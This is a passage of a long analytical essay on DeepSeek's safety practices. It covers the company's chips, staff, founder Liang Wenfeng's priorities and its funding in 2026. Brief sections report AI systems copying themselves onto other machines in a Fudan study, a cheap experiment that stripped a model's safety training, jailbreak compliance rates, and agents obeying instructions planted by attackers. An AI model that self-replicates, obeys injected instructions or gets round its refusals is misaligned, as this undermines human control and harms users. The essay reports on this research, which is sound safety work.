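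Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. It is unclear whether these included DeepSeek, then little known abroad. The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but the alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Singer points out that its recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company could therefore have signed mainly to stay on good terms with the ministry and get used to likely future rules, rather than out of fear of catastrophe.

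DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, only weeks after the signing. In those weeks it published no red-team results, no thresholds and no account of a safety team. That is too short a time to judge a promise to build an organisation, but being open about testing was easier, because a company that already had test results could have added a page of them to the R1 paper.

### What DeepSeek did without publishing it

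DeepSeek's publications set only a lower limit on its safety work, because the company did at least some work that it didn't disclose at first. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 106,000 prompts with answers that the researchers had labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to written guidelines. They used this dataset to train a separate model to score R1's responses, including the reasoning before each answer, and used the scores to reward R1 in the last stage of its training. The dataset was larger than the one they used to teach R1 to be helpful, which had 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek must have done this work before it released R1, but the first version of the paper left it out. The work appears to have been aimed at preventing harmful text, so it adds to the content safety total.

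DeepSeek also had to test its chatbot for China's regulator, because it ran a free public chat service before R1. It almost certainly did this work before R1 too, but companies give the results to the regulator and need not publish them. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in early 2024 sets out how a company should test a chatbot before opening it to the public. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, must draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and must get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. It must also show that the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers those it should not refuse. DeepSeek's 2,400 questions from January 2024 would have met the minimum size for the bank. This work is also content safety, since the risks in the document include political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights.

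DeepSeek's own general statement, an undated notice titled *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, is harder to use because it gives no date or results. In it, DeepSeek says that it has internal systems for managing risk, assesses the safety of its models and red-teams them. The company names privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse risks. It calls technology "neutral" and attributes the risk to how people use it. The notice probably dates from R1's release or later, because DeepSeek says there that it releases all its weights under the permissive MIT licence, which it began to do for its main models with R1.

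The only report of unpublished frontier tests at DeepSeek came in September 2025. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a South China Morning Post article whose unnamed sources said that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Nobody outside the company knows what it tested or when, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao describe the subject as risks to public safety and social stability, which in China can include political unrest, so some of the evaluation may have been content safety testing labelled as frontier risk. If DeepSeek did the evaluation before R1, its safety record at that point was better than it looks, but there is no evidence that it did.

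The same problem affects the safety results that DeepSeek added to the R1 paper when Nature published it that month. These included red-team tests based on a framework from Anthropic, tech360.tv reported. The results concern models from December 2024 and January 2025, but DeepSeek could have run the tests at any time up to publication.

Chang and Hsiao report an explanation from Sarah Sun, who directs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, for why a Chinese company might test its models for safety without publishing the results. She says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money. In China, she says, regulators and investors are less likely to accept a model that looks risky, so companies avoid drawing attention to the dangers.

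This fits DeepSeek before R1 only in part. The company had no outside investors to frighten or impress. It did have regulators, but it had already published the number of unsafe answers its first model gave, 103 out of 2,400, in categories those regulators care about. A finding that a model could help with a cyberattack would have been more awkward to publish, though, and DeepSeek was better known by the end of 2024. Liang's attitude to publishing also makes secrecy less likely. He told Yu in July 2024 that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything", and that technical people take satisfaction in seeing others follow their work. A company with this attitude would normally have published a study of dangerous capabilities, unless someone decided it was too sensitive.

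If DeepSeek ran frontier tests before R1 and chose not to publish the results, thin margins would not explain the missing publications, because the company had found the money for the tests.

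## If money was not the limit, were chips or staff?

DeepSeek could have paid for a small frontier safety team, but it might not have been able to get the chips and staff the work needed. From 2022, American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so even a company with plenty of cash could run short of compute. Any GPU-hours DeepSeek used for safety were unavailable for training. It may also have lacked people, since it was small and probably few researchers in China specialised in severe AI risks.

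### DeepSeek's chips under export controls

The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in 2022. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rule, and in October 2023 the United States banned those too, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. Through 2024, the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could legally buy was the H20, which is much weaker for training.

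DeepSeek's own papers confirm two groups of chips, the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought before the export controls and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the A100 cluster, called Fire-Flyer 2. High-Flyer chose a version of the chip that ran at about 83 percent of the speed of Nvidia's own servers for 60 percent of the price. The same paper estimates that AI developers need "at least tens of thousands of GPUs", because they often train several models at once. By that standard DeepSeek was short of chips, although few Chinese companies had as many.

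Outside estimates are higher. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) divides an estimated 50,000 or so newer chips into roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and a remainder that was probably mostly H20s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, are the most doubtful part of the estimate. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* mentions reports of smuggling into China but no evidence that DeepSeek took part.

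DeepSeek had reason to use its compute sparingly even if the higher estimate is right. Liang told Yu in July 2024 that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another to the use of data. He had also said in 2023 that original research costs more than copying a published model, because researchers have to run many experiments and comparisons.

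V3 then narrowed the gap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. DeepSeek needed about an eleventh of the GPU-hours, on chips with slower connections between them. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is roughly right, the company had less compute than its American rivals and also needed less.

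### What one percent of V3 would have cost

Suppose DeepSeek had set aside compute for safety equal to one percent of V3's final training run. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the sum is

0.01 × 2,788,000 = 27,880 GPU-hours

27,880 × $2 = $55,760.

The dollar figure would be the true cost of the GPU-hours only if DeepSeek could replace them at that price. The opportunity cost of a GPU-hour is the value of its best alternative use. If DeepSeek couldn't rent as many chips as it wanted, that was whatever the hour would have added to the next model, which could be worth far more than $2.

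The loss can be measured in training instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of training text. At that rate, 27,880 GPU-hours would process about 155 billion of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3 was trained on. That is less than fourteen hours of running time on the 2,048 chips.

A model trained on one percent less compute would be very slightly worse. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so one percent less compute would raise the error by about 0.05 percent. Later work has revised these laws, but no plausible revision would make the effect large. Even if a GPU-hour was worth ten times its rent to DeepSeek, that one percent of compute would have been worth about $560,000.

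### Cheap and expensive safety work

Developers rarely publish how much compute their tests for dangerous capabilities use, but DeepSeek's own figures allow an estimate. On the day covered by its published running costs, its 1,814 chips generated about 168 billion tokens, or 3.9 million per GPU-hour. At that rate, a test of 10,000 questions, with ten answers to each question and 2,000 tokens per answer, would generate 200 million tokens and take about 52 GPU-hours.

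A busy public service uses its chips more efficiently than a research team running occasional tests, so the real figure could be ten times higher. Tests in which the model works through a long hacking task also take more compute, because the model has to reread its earlier work at every step. If such a test took fifty times as much, it would need 2,600 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the one percent.

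Small alignment studies can be just as cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single GPU and less than $200, or under 100 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, to retrain Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B until it refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. A similar experiment on its own models would have been especially useful to DeepSeek, which released its weights and could have checked how easily a stranger could undo its safety training.

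*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the compute used in three larger projects to adapt existing models. Two adapted models to Southeast Asian languages, and the third was the reinforcement learning stage of M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax. None of these projects was about safety, but safety training uses the same methods with different examples, so they give a sense of scale.

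| Work | GPU-hours | Share of V3's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Test of 10,000 questions, ten answers each | about 52 | 0.002% |
| Undoing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model | up to 100 | 0.004% |
| Adapting a 9-billion-parameter model | 1,350 | 0.05% |
| All of V3's post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| **One percent of V3** | **27,880** | **1%** |
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model | 76,160 | 2.7% |
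| Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 | 258,048 | 9.3% |
| Pre-training V3 a second time | 2,664,000 | 96% |

The chips differ from row to row, so the shares are approximate. Still, one percent of V3's compute would have been enough for hundreds of simple tests, or for about twenty projects the size of the 9-billion-parameter one. Documentation and red-teaming by people typing into a chat window use almost no compute.

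Some safety research takes as much computing power as training a large model. DeepSeek would have had to pre-train a second V3 without papers on dangerous pathogens to learn whether removing them makes a model of that size less dangerous. A safety training stage on the scale of M1's reinforcement learning would have occupied 512 chips for three weeks. DeepSeek had a good reason to avoid such projects when its researchers also wanted chips for other work.

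### Whether DeepSeek rationed its chips

DeepSeek's internal rules suggest that computing power was not tightly rationed. Liang told Yu in 2024 that anyone on the team could use the training cluster at any time without approval. According to Patel and colleagues, its job advertisements offered access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. Both statements were partly aimed at recruits, and the reality may have been stricter. But if they are even roughly true, a researcher who wanted to run a 52-hour test could have done so without asking. Liang also said that management allocated resources from the top once an idea showed promise, so a big safety training run would have needed his support.

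Fire-Flyer 2 also had spare capacity before DeepSeek existed. High-Flyer reported that the cluster ran 56.74 million GPU-hours in one year, probably 2022, and that 15.33 million of them were idle capacity it gave to research support. These idle hours were more than five times the GPU-hours of V3's final run, although on slower chips. DeepSeek's own experiments presumably filled much of this capacity from 2023, so the figure doesn't prove that chips were unused in 2024.

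The export controls also affected safety testing less than training. Testing mostly consists of running a finished model, and the H20, which DeepSeek could still buy legally in 2024, is well suited to that. Patel and colleagues note that it has more and faster memory than the H100, which made it efficient for serving DeepSeek's models.

### How many people DeepSeek had

Staff were probably scarcer than chips. Liang told Yu in May 2023 that DeepSeek was borrowing people from High-Flyer because it was short of manpower. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees by January 2025. Four people working full-time on frontier safety would have been nearly 3 percent of its staff, while their tests would have used a much smaller share of its compute.

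The author lists of DeepSeek's papers show how it divided its staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 223 people across five papers published between January 2024 and early 2025. For V3, they found 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. The V3 list is longer than the payroll, partly because it includes people who had already left. It has no safety category, though some of the researchers may have worked on safety.

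DeepSeek found people for work that the law required or its models needed. Its first general paper, from January 2024, credited a compliance team of seven and 36 data annotators, in addition to the 20 experts who wrote its content safety questions. If DeepSeek could spare seven people for compliance when it was six months old, it could probably have spared two or three for frontier testing a year later.

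### Whether it could have hired safety researchers

Liang preferred to hire for ability over experience. He told Yu that the people behind V2 were mostly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their degrees and people a few years out of university, and that none had returned from overseas. This may have limited DeepSeek's contact with frontier safety research, which was concentrated in the United States and Britain. Young engineers who had never worked there would have had few colleagues to learn it from.

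Zegart and Johnston argue that the staff were more experienced than this story suggests. DeepSeek's median author had 249 citations, against 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's safety report for o1, and DeepSeek's authors did slightly better on a measure of consistent publication. Of the 201 authors whose employers and universities they could trace, 49 had been linked to an American institution at some point. These figures are probably too high, because the study relies on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that can confuse people with the same name. The study lists Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although Yu describes his background as entirely domestic.

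Some researchers in China specialised in severe AI risks in 2024, though it is unclear how many, and several worked at universities where DeepSeek recruited. Zegart and Johnston found 21 DeepSeek authors with links to Peking University, more than to any other university. A team led from Peking University published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues) in October 2023. In December 2024 Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems built on two open models could copy themselves onto other machines without help. The system using Meta's Llama succeeded in half of the trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen in 90 percent. The researchers had prepared the setting for the trials, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could escape from a real company. But they show that a Chinese university team had the skills and the chips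 to test for loss of human control before R1 came out.

DeepSeek could also compete for such people. Patel and colleagues report that it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, well above what rival Chinese companies offered. Its pool of authors had grown to 356 by April 2026, according to the Hoover Institution (2026), so it could recruit on a large scale when it chose to. It also trusted new graduates to redesign the core of a language model, so it could have trusted them to learn how to test models.

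### Which missing work a shortage could explain

A shortage of chips is a good explanation for the absence of large safety training runs and of experiments that require training a big model twice, which few developers anywhere did at V3's scale. It does not explain well the absence of published safety tests, which would have taken a tiny share of the compute for one training run.

A shortage of staff explains more than a shortage of chips. Meta's study of whether Llama 3 helped people with hacking involved 62 of its own staff, equal to about two-fifths of DeepSeek's workforce. DeepSeek could have recruited volunteers elsewhere, but someone would still have had to design and supervise the study. Tests related to biological weapons need specialists whom a small AI company doesn't normally employ. The lack of staff is also a fair excuse for the scarce safety work in 2023, when DeepSeek was still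 assembling its first team.

By late 2024, a shortage of chips or staff explains much less of the missing safety work. Running WMDP, the free question set, would have taken one engineer a few days. A few people could have spent a week trying to misuse V3 and described the results in the technical report, which already ran to more than 40 pages. Writing a policy on when to withhold a model's weights would have required no chips, although Liang would have had to decide what he was willing to withhold.

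## What did DeepSeek's leaders say they wanted, and what rewarded them?

Liang gave only two long interviews before R1 made him famous, both to Yu at Waves, who published them on 23 May 2023 and 17 July 2024. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang otherwise stayed mostly out of public view.

### What Liang told Yu

Liang's goal in both interviews was artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told Yu in 2023 that DeepSeek would start with language models, add vision later and leave applications to others. He said his motive was curiosity. He suspected that human thinking might be a process of language, in which case a language model could develop into a general intelligence, and he wanted to find out. A year later he said AGI might take "two, five, or ten years". He was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle more than text, and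 on natural language. Mathematics and code attracted him because, as in Go, a system can check its answers and so teach itself.

Liang had little interest in profit beyond what kept the company going. When Yu called unlimited spending on research crazy for a business, Liang replied that he probably could not find a commercial reason for it. In 2024 he said that Chinese companies had put making money ahead of innovation for thirty years. He thought they now had enough capital but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. Colleagues told The Wall Street Journal that neither wealth nor fame motivated him, according to Fortune (2025).

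Liang's remark that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that the chip ban was, comes from the 2024 interview. Some accounts date it to 2023, but Liang was still looking for funders then. In the interview, he was answering Yu, who had asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money and had mentioned reports that High-Flyer would list it on the stock market. Liang was explaining why he did not need investors a year after investors had turned him down, so he had reason to make doing without them sound like a choice. The date still matters for the thin-margin explanation, because the price war was already two months old and low prices should have been hurting DeepSeek.

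Liang also had moral aims. He wanted China to become "a contributor instead of freeriding" on Western technology. In 2023 he said he wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, so that a few companies did not monopolise them, and in 2024 he ruled out ever keeping DeepSeek's models closed. Apart from any financial pressure, this commitment to openness makes frontier safety work awkward, because a test for dangerous capabilities is of limited use to an open-weights company unless it is willing to withhold or change a model that fails.

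Liang did not bring up severe AI risks in either interview, and Yu did not ask about them. When they discussed what could go wrong, they talked about failed experiments and wasted money. In 2023, Liang said High-Flyer had no written corporate culture because written rules get in the way of innovation. A frontier safety policy is a set of written rules that limits what researchers may release, so he might have disliked one even if it cost nothing.

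DeepSeek's mission statement is just as narrow. On Hugging Face, where it publishes its weights, DeepSeek calls itself "dedicated to making AGI a reality" and promises to pursue this with curiosity and "long-termism", which here probably means patience rather than the philosophical view that future generations matter greatly. The editors of ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published an English translation of Yu's second interview, pointed out that the statement leaves out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity. A founder who put safety near the top of the company's priorities would probably have mentioned it, though a mention would have proved little because it is so easy to add.

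### What he told investors in 2026

Liang's message hardly changed when he began to raise money. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May that he had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation. A source told Jiang that Liang said at an online meeting that month that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May.

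A purported transcript of the meeting spread online in July. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified it. They also reported that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. His reaction makes it likely that at least some of the text is genuine.

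If it is, "anything else" mainly meant products and fashionable areas of research. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang called the work that mattered the "main quest". He excluded world models, systems that learn to simulate their surroundings, and said DeepSeek had deliberately left many of its products unimproved. He did not mention safety work as something to avoid, but most frontier safety work does not make a model more intelligent, so a company that follows his rule would leave it out unless someone argued for an exception. ChinaTalk found that no one, including the investors, raised the dangers of AGI in the four hours.

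In a translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, Liang said the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help build the one after it. He thought progress might become non-linear as AI took over more of the research. People who study loss of human control worry about this process because it could outpace the tests and safeguards around it. Liang presented it only as the fastest route to AGI.

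He also said that hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods confidently, was a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but not a priority. He said half of the core researchers were labelling data because he thought it decided how capable the models became, so he was evidently willing to put his scarcest people on tedious work that he considered important. These remarks come from 2026, so they reflect his priorities before R1 only if those stayed the same. His views on AGI, profit and openness had barely changed in three years.

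### How much the silence proves

Silence in interviews is weak evidence because a founder mostly answers the questions he gets. Suppose that a founder who ranked frontier safety high would have raised it unprompted half the time, and that one who ranked it low would have done so one time in ten. The chance of silence is then 0.5 for the first founder and 0.9 for the second. Someone who began with even odds should conclude, after reading one silent interview, that the chance of a low ranking is

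0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 64 percent.

These probabilities are guesses, and a second interview with the same reporter adds less evidence than the first. DeepSeek also said little publicly on any subject. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that the company publishes no long policy recommendations and does not parade its executives at global summits.

When DeepSeek senior researcher Chen Deli spoke publicly about AI's harms in November 2025, he talked about jobs. He was speaking at a government-organised internet conference in Wuzhen, the company's first public appearance in almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Gizmodo quoted him as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its effect on society. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*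 reported that he expected AI could take over most human work within ten to twenty years, and that he said technology companies would then have to act as "defenders". Thorbecke described the subject as one Beijing had spent years trying to bury. If DeepSeek was willing to raise it at an official event, fear of officials does not fully explain its silence on cyberattacks or loss of control. By then, though, the company was famous and could be bolder than in 2024.

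### What DeepSeek stood to gain or lose

A leader can also give safety low priority because nothing around him rewards it. DeepSeek had no legal duty to test for severe risks, while approval for a chatbot with content problems could take months, as it had for Baidu's.

Customers had little reason or power to ask for such tests. Before R1, the people who paid DeepSeek were mostly developers attracted by a good model at a low price. Those who downloaded the weights paid nothing, so they had no business to take elsewhere. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek to their internal systems after R1 came out. DeepSeek had published no frontier tests, so these users evidently did not insist on them.

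The lack of outside investors had a similar effect. Interconnected praised Liang's self-funding because it let the whole company work on AGI research "and nothing else". Self-funding also meant that before 2026 DeepSeek had no outside shareholders to ask what it would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

DeepSeek was rewarded for its engineering. Yu reported in the introduction to the 2024 interview that an analyst at SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and that a former OpenAI employee had copied its training setup. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the company's talent. Liang valued such recognition, and he told Yu that hard problems attracted the best recruits. The state also honoured him for innovation. Officials invited him to a symposium in January 2025 to give his views on government policy, and the next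 month he met President Xi Jinping at a televised symposium. These honours came too late to explain the earlier lack of safety work, but they gave him no reason to do more of it.

DeepSeek's hiring probably strengthened these tendencies. Liang said in 2023 that High-Flyer made sure its recruits shared the same values, and DeepSeek then let its researchers choose many of their own projects. By 2026, according to ChinaTalk, management was trying to keep assigned tasks below half of everyone's working time. Researchers could have started no safety projects even if Liang never rejected one, because he had hired people for their passion and curiosity about building AGI, and such people seldom choose to look for reasons not to release it.

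### The view from behind the frontier

DeepSeek's leaders may also have believed that their models were too weak to be dangerous. This was a reasonable view in July 2024, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 sixteen months earlier and no catastrophe had followed. Liang did not make this argument to Yu, but his estimate of a fourfold gap in computing efficiency suggests he felt behind. ChinaTalk saw a related attitude in 2026 and remarked that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

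The argument is weaker for a company that releases its weights. OpenAI could cut off someone who misused GPT-4, but DeepSeek had no such control over V2, so a weaker open model can add more danger than a stronger closed one. DeepSeek was also catching up. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview said an R1 model had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. OpenAI had rated o1 a "medium" risk for help with weapons such as biological ones. Scores in mathematics and code don't measure knowledge of weapons, but a company that had matched o1 on reasoning could no longer assume it was safe because it was behind. Liang also forecast that AGI might be two years away, and a leader who feared it would have wanted a few people to start learning right away how to test for danger.

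DeepSeek could also rely on safety research by others. Published research is a public good, since one company's use of a method doesn't stop others from using it. DeepSeek used Anthropic's Constitutional AI to train V3 without having to invent it, and a small company can sensibly leave such inventions to richer ones. But only DeepSeek could test its models before release, because nobody else had the weights.

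Liang had also told Yu that Chinese companies must stop relying on other people's inventions. He said a DeepSeek team spent months on the memory-saving design behind V2, which the company then gave away, though no law or customer required it to. He was willing to share designs as a public good but showed no sign of wanting to contribute safety work, and this contrast is the strongest evidence for the priorities explanation. It is not conclusive, because the V2 design also cut DeepSeek's running costs and impressed possible recruits. A published test of V2's knowledge of pathogens would not have cut costs and would probably have done little for recruitment.

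### Telling a preference from a response to conditions

In the budget model, the weight a combines all these influences. They can be separated by looking at a single piece of safety work, such as a test for dangerous capabilities. Let p be the chance, in the leader's view, that the test would prevent a severe harm. Let H be how much he would give to prevent that harm, and K the cost of the test, including any trouble from publishing a bad result. Let R be what outsiders would give him for running it, plus any penalty he would avoid. He runs the test if

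p × H + R > K.

The table compares two leaders for whom the test costs 5 days of staff time. The numbers are invented and also in staff days.

| Leader | p | H | p × H, with R = 0 | p × H after evidence raises p to 1 in 100 | p × H + R after a law makes R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, doubts the danger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 101 |
| Believes in the danger, cares little | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 101 |

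Neither leader runs the test at first, and both run it once the law requires it. They act differently only after strong new evidence of danger, when the leader who cares runs the test and the other still does not. A company's response to a new law is therefore poor evidence of its leader's values. Its response to an alarming result is much better evidence, provided the law and the company's customers have not changed.

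The evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly completed by September 2025 could have been such a response, since its models had improved sharply. But Chinese regulators were also paying more attention to AI risks by then, so R had probably risen too. Any frontier tests that DeepSeek ran before R1 and kept private would be stronger evidence, because it could not have expected outside reward for them.

The small size of K is the most useful clue about the period before R1. If DeepSeek did not run even a free multiple-choice test, Liang either thought the danger was extremely unlikely or cared very little about it, unless he thought testing could get the company into trouble or the idea never reached him. Internal messages from late 2024 could show which. If a researcher offered to test V3's hacking skills and Liang refused after hearing why it mattered, his refusal reflected a preference. If he answered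 that V3 was too weak to worry about, he was acting on a belief that a bad test result could have changed.

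## Did safety work grow when outside money arrived?

DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026 and published its first frontier safety work less than six months later. This sequence fits the thin-margin explanation. But DeepSeek had begun to publish more about safety in 2025, when High-Flyer was still funding it, and by late 2026 it also had stronger models and faced more demanding regulators and more critics.

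### Criticism and disclosure in 2025

R1's fame attracted testers, and less than two weeks after its release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on it under adversarial conditions. The model refused none. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also an open-weights model, refused only 4 percent, while OpenAI's o1-preview refused about three-quarters.

In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model was the worst his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. Amodei runs a rival company and had argued for tighter chip controls on China, so he was not neutral. Governments mostly worried about personal data. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among those that blocked the app or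 banned it from government devices, and reports that NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it.

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting around refusals, an updated version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The Trump administration had asked CAISI to examine Chinese models and wanted other countries to buy American ones, but the gap is too large for the choice of tests alone to explain.

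DeepSeek had published safety material of its own before CAISI reported. On 1 September, the day China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, it issued a notice about how its models work and how it trains them. DeepSeek said it "has always prioritised AI security" and warned users about hallucination and abuse, according to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. The timing suggests that DeepSeek wrote the notice at least partly for the regulator.

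The safety material in the R1 paper, which Nature published on 17 September, was much more substantial. DeepSeek ran R1 on six public safety benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own in 28 categories, and tested it in 50 languages. It rated R1's safety as moderate without filters, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and much better with the filters used in its public service. Attempts to get round refusals made every model much less safe, and the open models in the comparison, R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, did especially badly. DeepSeek advised people who run R1 themselves to add similar filters.

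These tests mostly count as content safety. Some of the questions dealt with weapons and hacking, but DeepSeek measured whether R1 would refuse them, not how much it could help someone who had got past its refusals. DeepSeek also compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, so it must have run at least that part of the testing after R1 was available to download.

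The journal's peer reviewers were probably the immediate cause of the disclosure. Nature reported that DeepSeek had added detail about safety and training data in response to their comments. DeepSeek wanted the prestige of a paper in Nature, which required disclosure, so it published dozens of pages of technical detail without new investors or a change in its prices. If Chang and Hsiao's report that month was right, DeepSeek also ran an unpublished frontier evaluation on High-Flyer's money.

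### Two rounds of investment

DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026, in a deal that Jiang reported valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Liang contributed around 20 billion yuan himself, so outsiders put in about 30 billion. Most of the outside investors reportedly received no voting rights, and Jiang wrote that Liang's contribution would keep him in charge.

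The second round, in October, was twice as large. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* described its backers as leading Chinese technology investors and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's summary of that report, gives the total as 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. State investors contributed 27 percent, up from 2 percent in June, which implies that their contribution rose from about 1 billion yuan to 28 billion.

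Company filings support the total. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found that the October investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a single partnership, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. That share is worth about 106 billion yuan, almost exactly the reported sum. Tencent and the battery maker CATL each contributed about 9.6 percent of the round, and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile about 7.7 percent.

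DeepSeek had originally aimed to raise 50 billion yuan in October. According to The Information, it doubled the target because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. Higher chip prices reduce slack by raising C0, the minimum a developer must spend to stay in the race, but a reserve against a bubble is money the company doesn't need yet, which is close to the definition of slack.

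DeepSeek was also charging customers more. The test firm Vals AI (2026) found that V4.1 Flash, a small, fast model released in September, had list prices two to four times its predecessor's. DeepSeek had started the price war, so the increase is a sign that the squeeze on margins had eased.

The two rounds together raised 155.5 billion yuan, or about $23 billion. That equals about 160 years of High-Flyer's pre-R1 fees, on the best assumption about those fees. A year of the $25 million testing programme that Astral Codex Ten described would cost about 0.1% of the total.

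### Where the money went

DeepSeek's spending went mainly towards people and chips. On 25 June it announced that it wanted to "at least double the size of every department". Xu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek on hiring spree* that it advertised 33 kinds of job in seven categories. The jobs it highlighted included engineers for servers, training data and supercomputers, and product managers for specialised data in fields such as medicine and law. It told applicants that humanity stood "on the eve of AGI". Xu names no safety post, but does not list every job.

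On 8 September DeepSeek opened about 150 more positions, all for engineers with two to ten years of experience. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, noted that none was for AI research. The engineers would work on DeepSeek's research platform, its API and online services, and the computing systems that run AI agents. It means little that the list included no safety researchers, since DeepSeek was not advertising for any researchers. But the two announcements do show which shortages the company wanted to publicize.

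Tao reported that DeepSeek had more than 300 employees by the time it released V4, twice the estimate for the start of 2025. The June plan, if carried out, would raise that to over 600. A four-person frontier safety team would then be less than 1 percent of the staff, compared with nearly 3 percent before R1.

Tao also reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's next-generation AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At 100,000 yuan each, the price High-Flyer paid per chip in 2021, they would cost 16 billion yuan. The real price may be quite different, and buildings, power and Nvidia chips would add to the total. But 16 billion yuan is only about a tenth of what DeepSeek raised, so even a project this large need not have used up the new money.

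### V4 and the outside tests

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, before the outside money arrived. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes what the company kept and changed from V3's design. According to Chen's review in May, DeepSeek released V4 with no more published frontier testing than V3 had.

The one new document was DeepSeek's model card for V4, which describes the model's intended uses and lists the "technical means for model integration", "required hardware" and "required software". The European Union's template for documenting general-purpose AI models uses the same headings. So DeepSeek was preparing paperwork for European regulators, and if it issued the card with the April preview, it did so before it had outside shareholders.

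DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro, its larger model, on 13 August. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) linked the launch to an effort to regain ground from faster-moving Chinese rivals.

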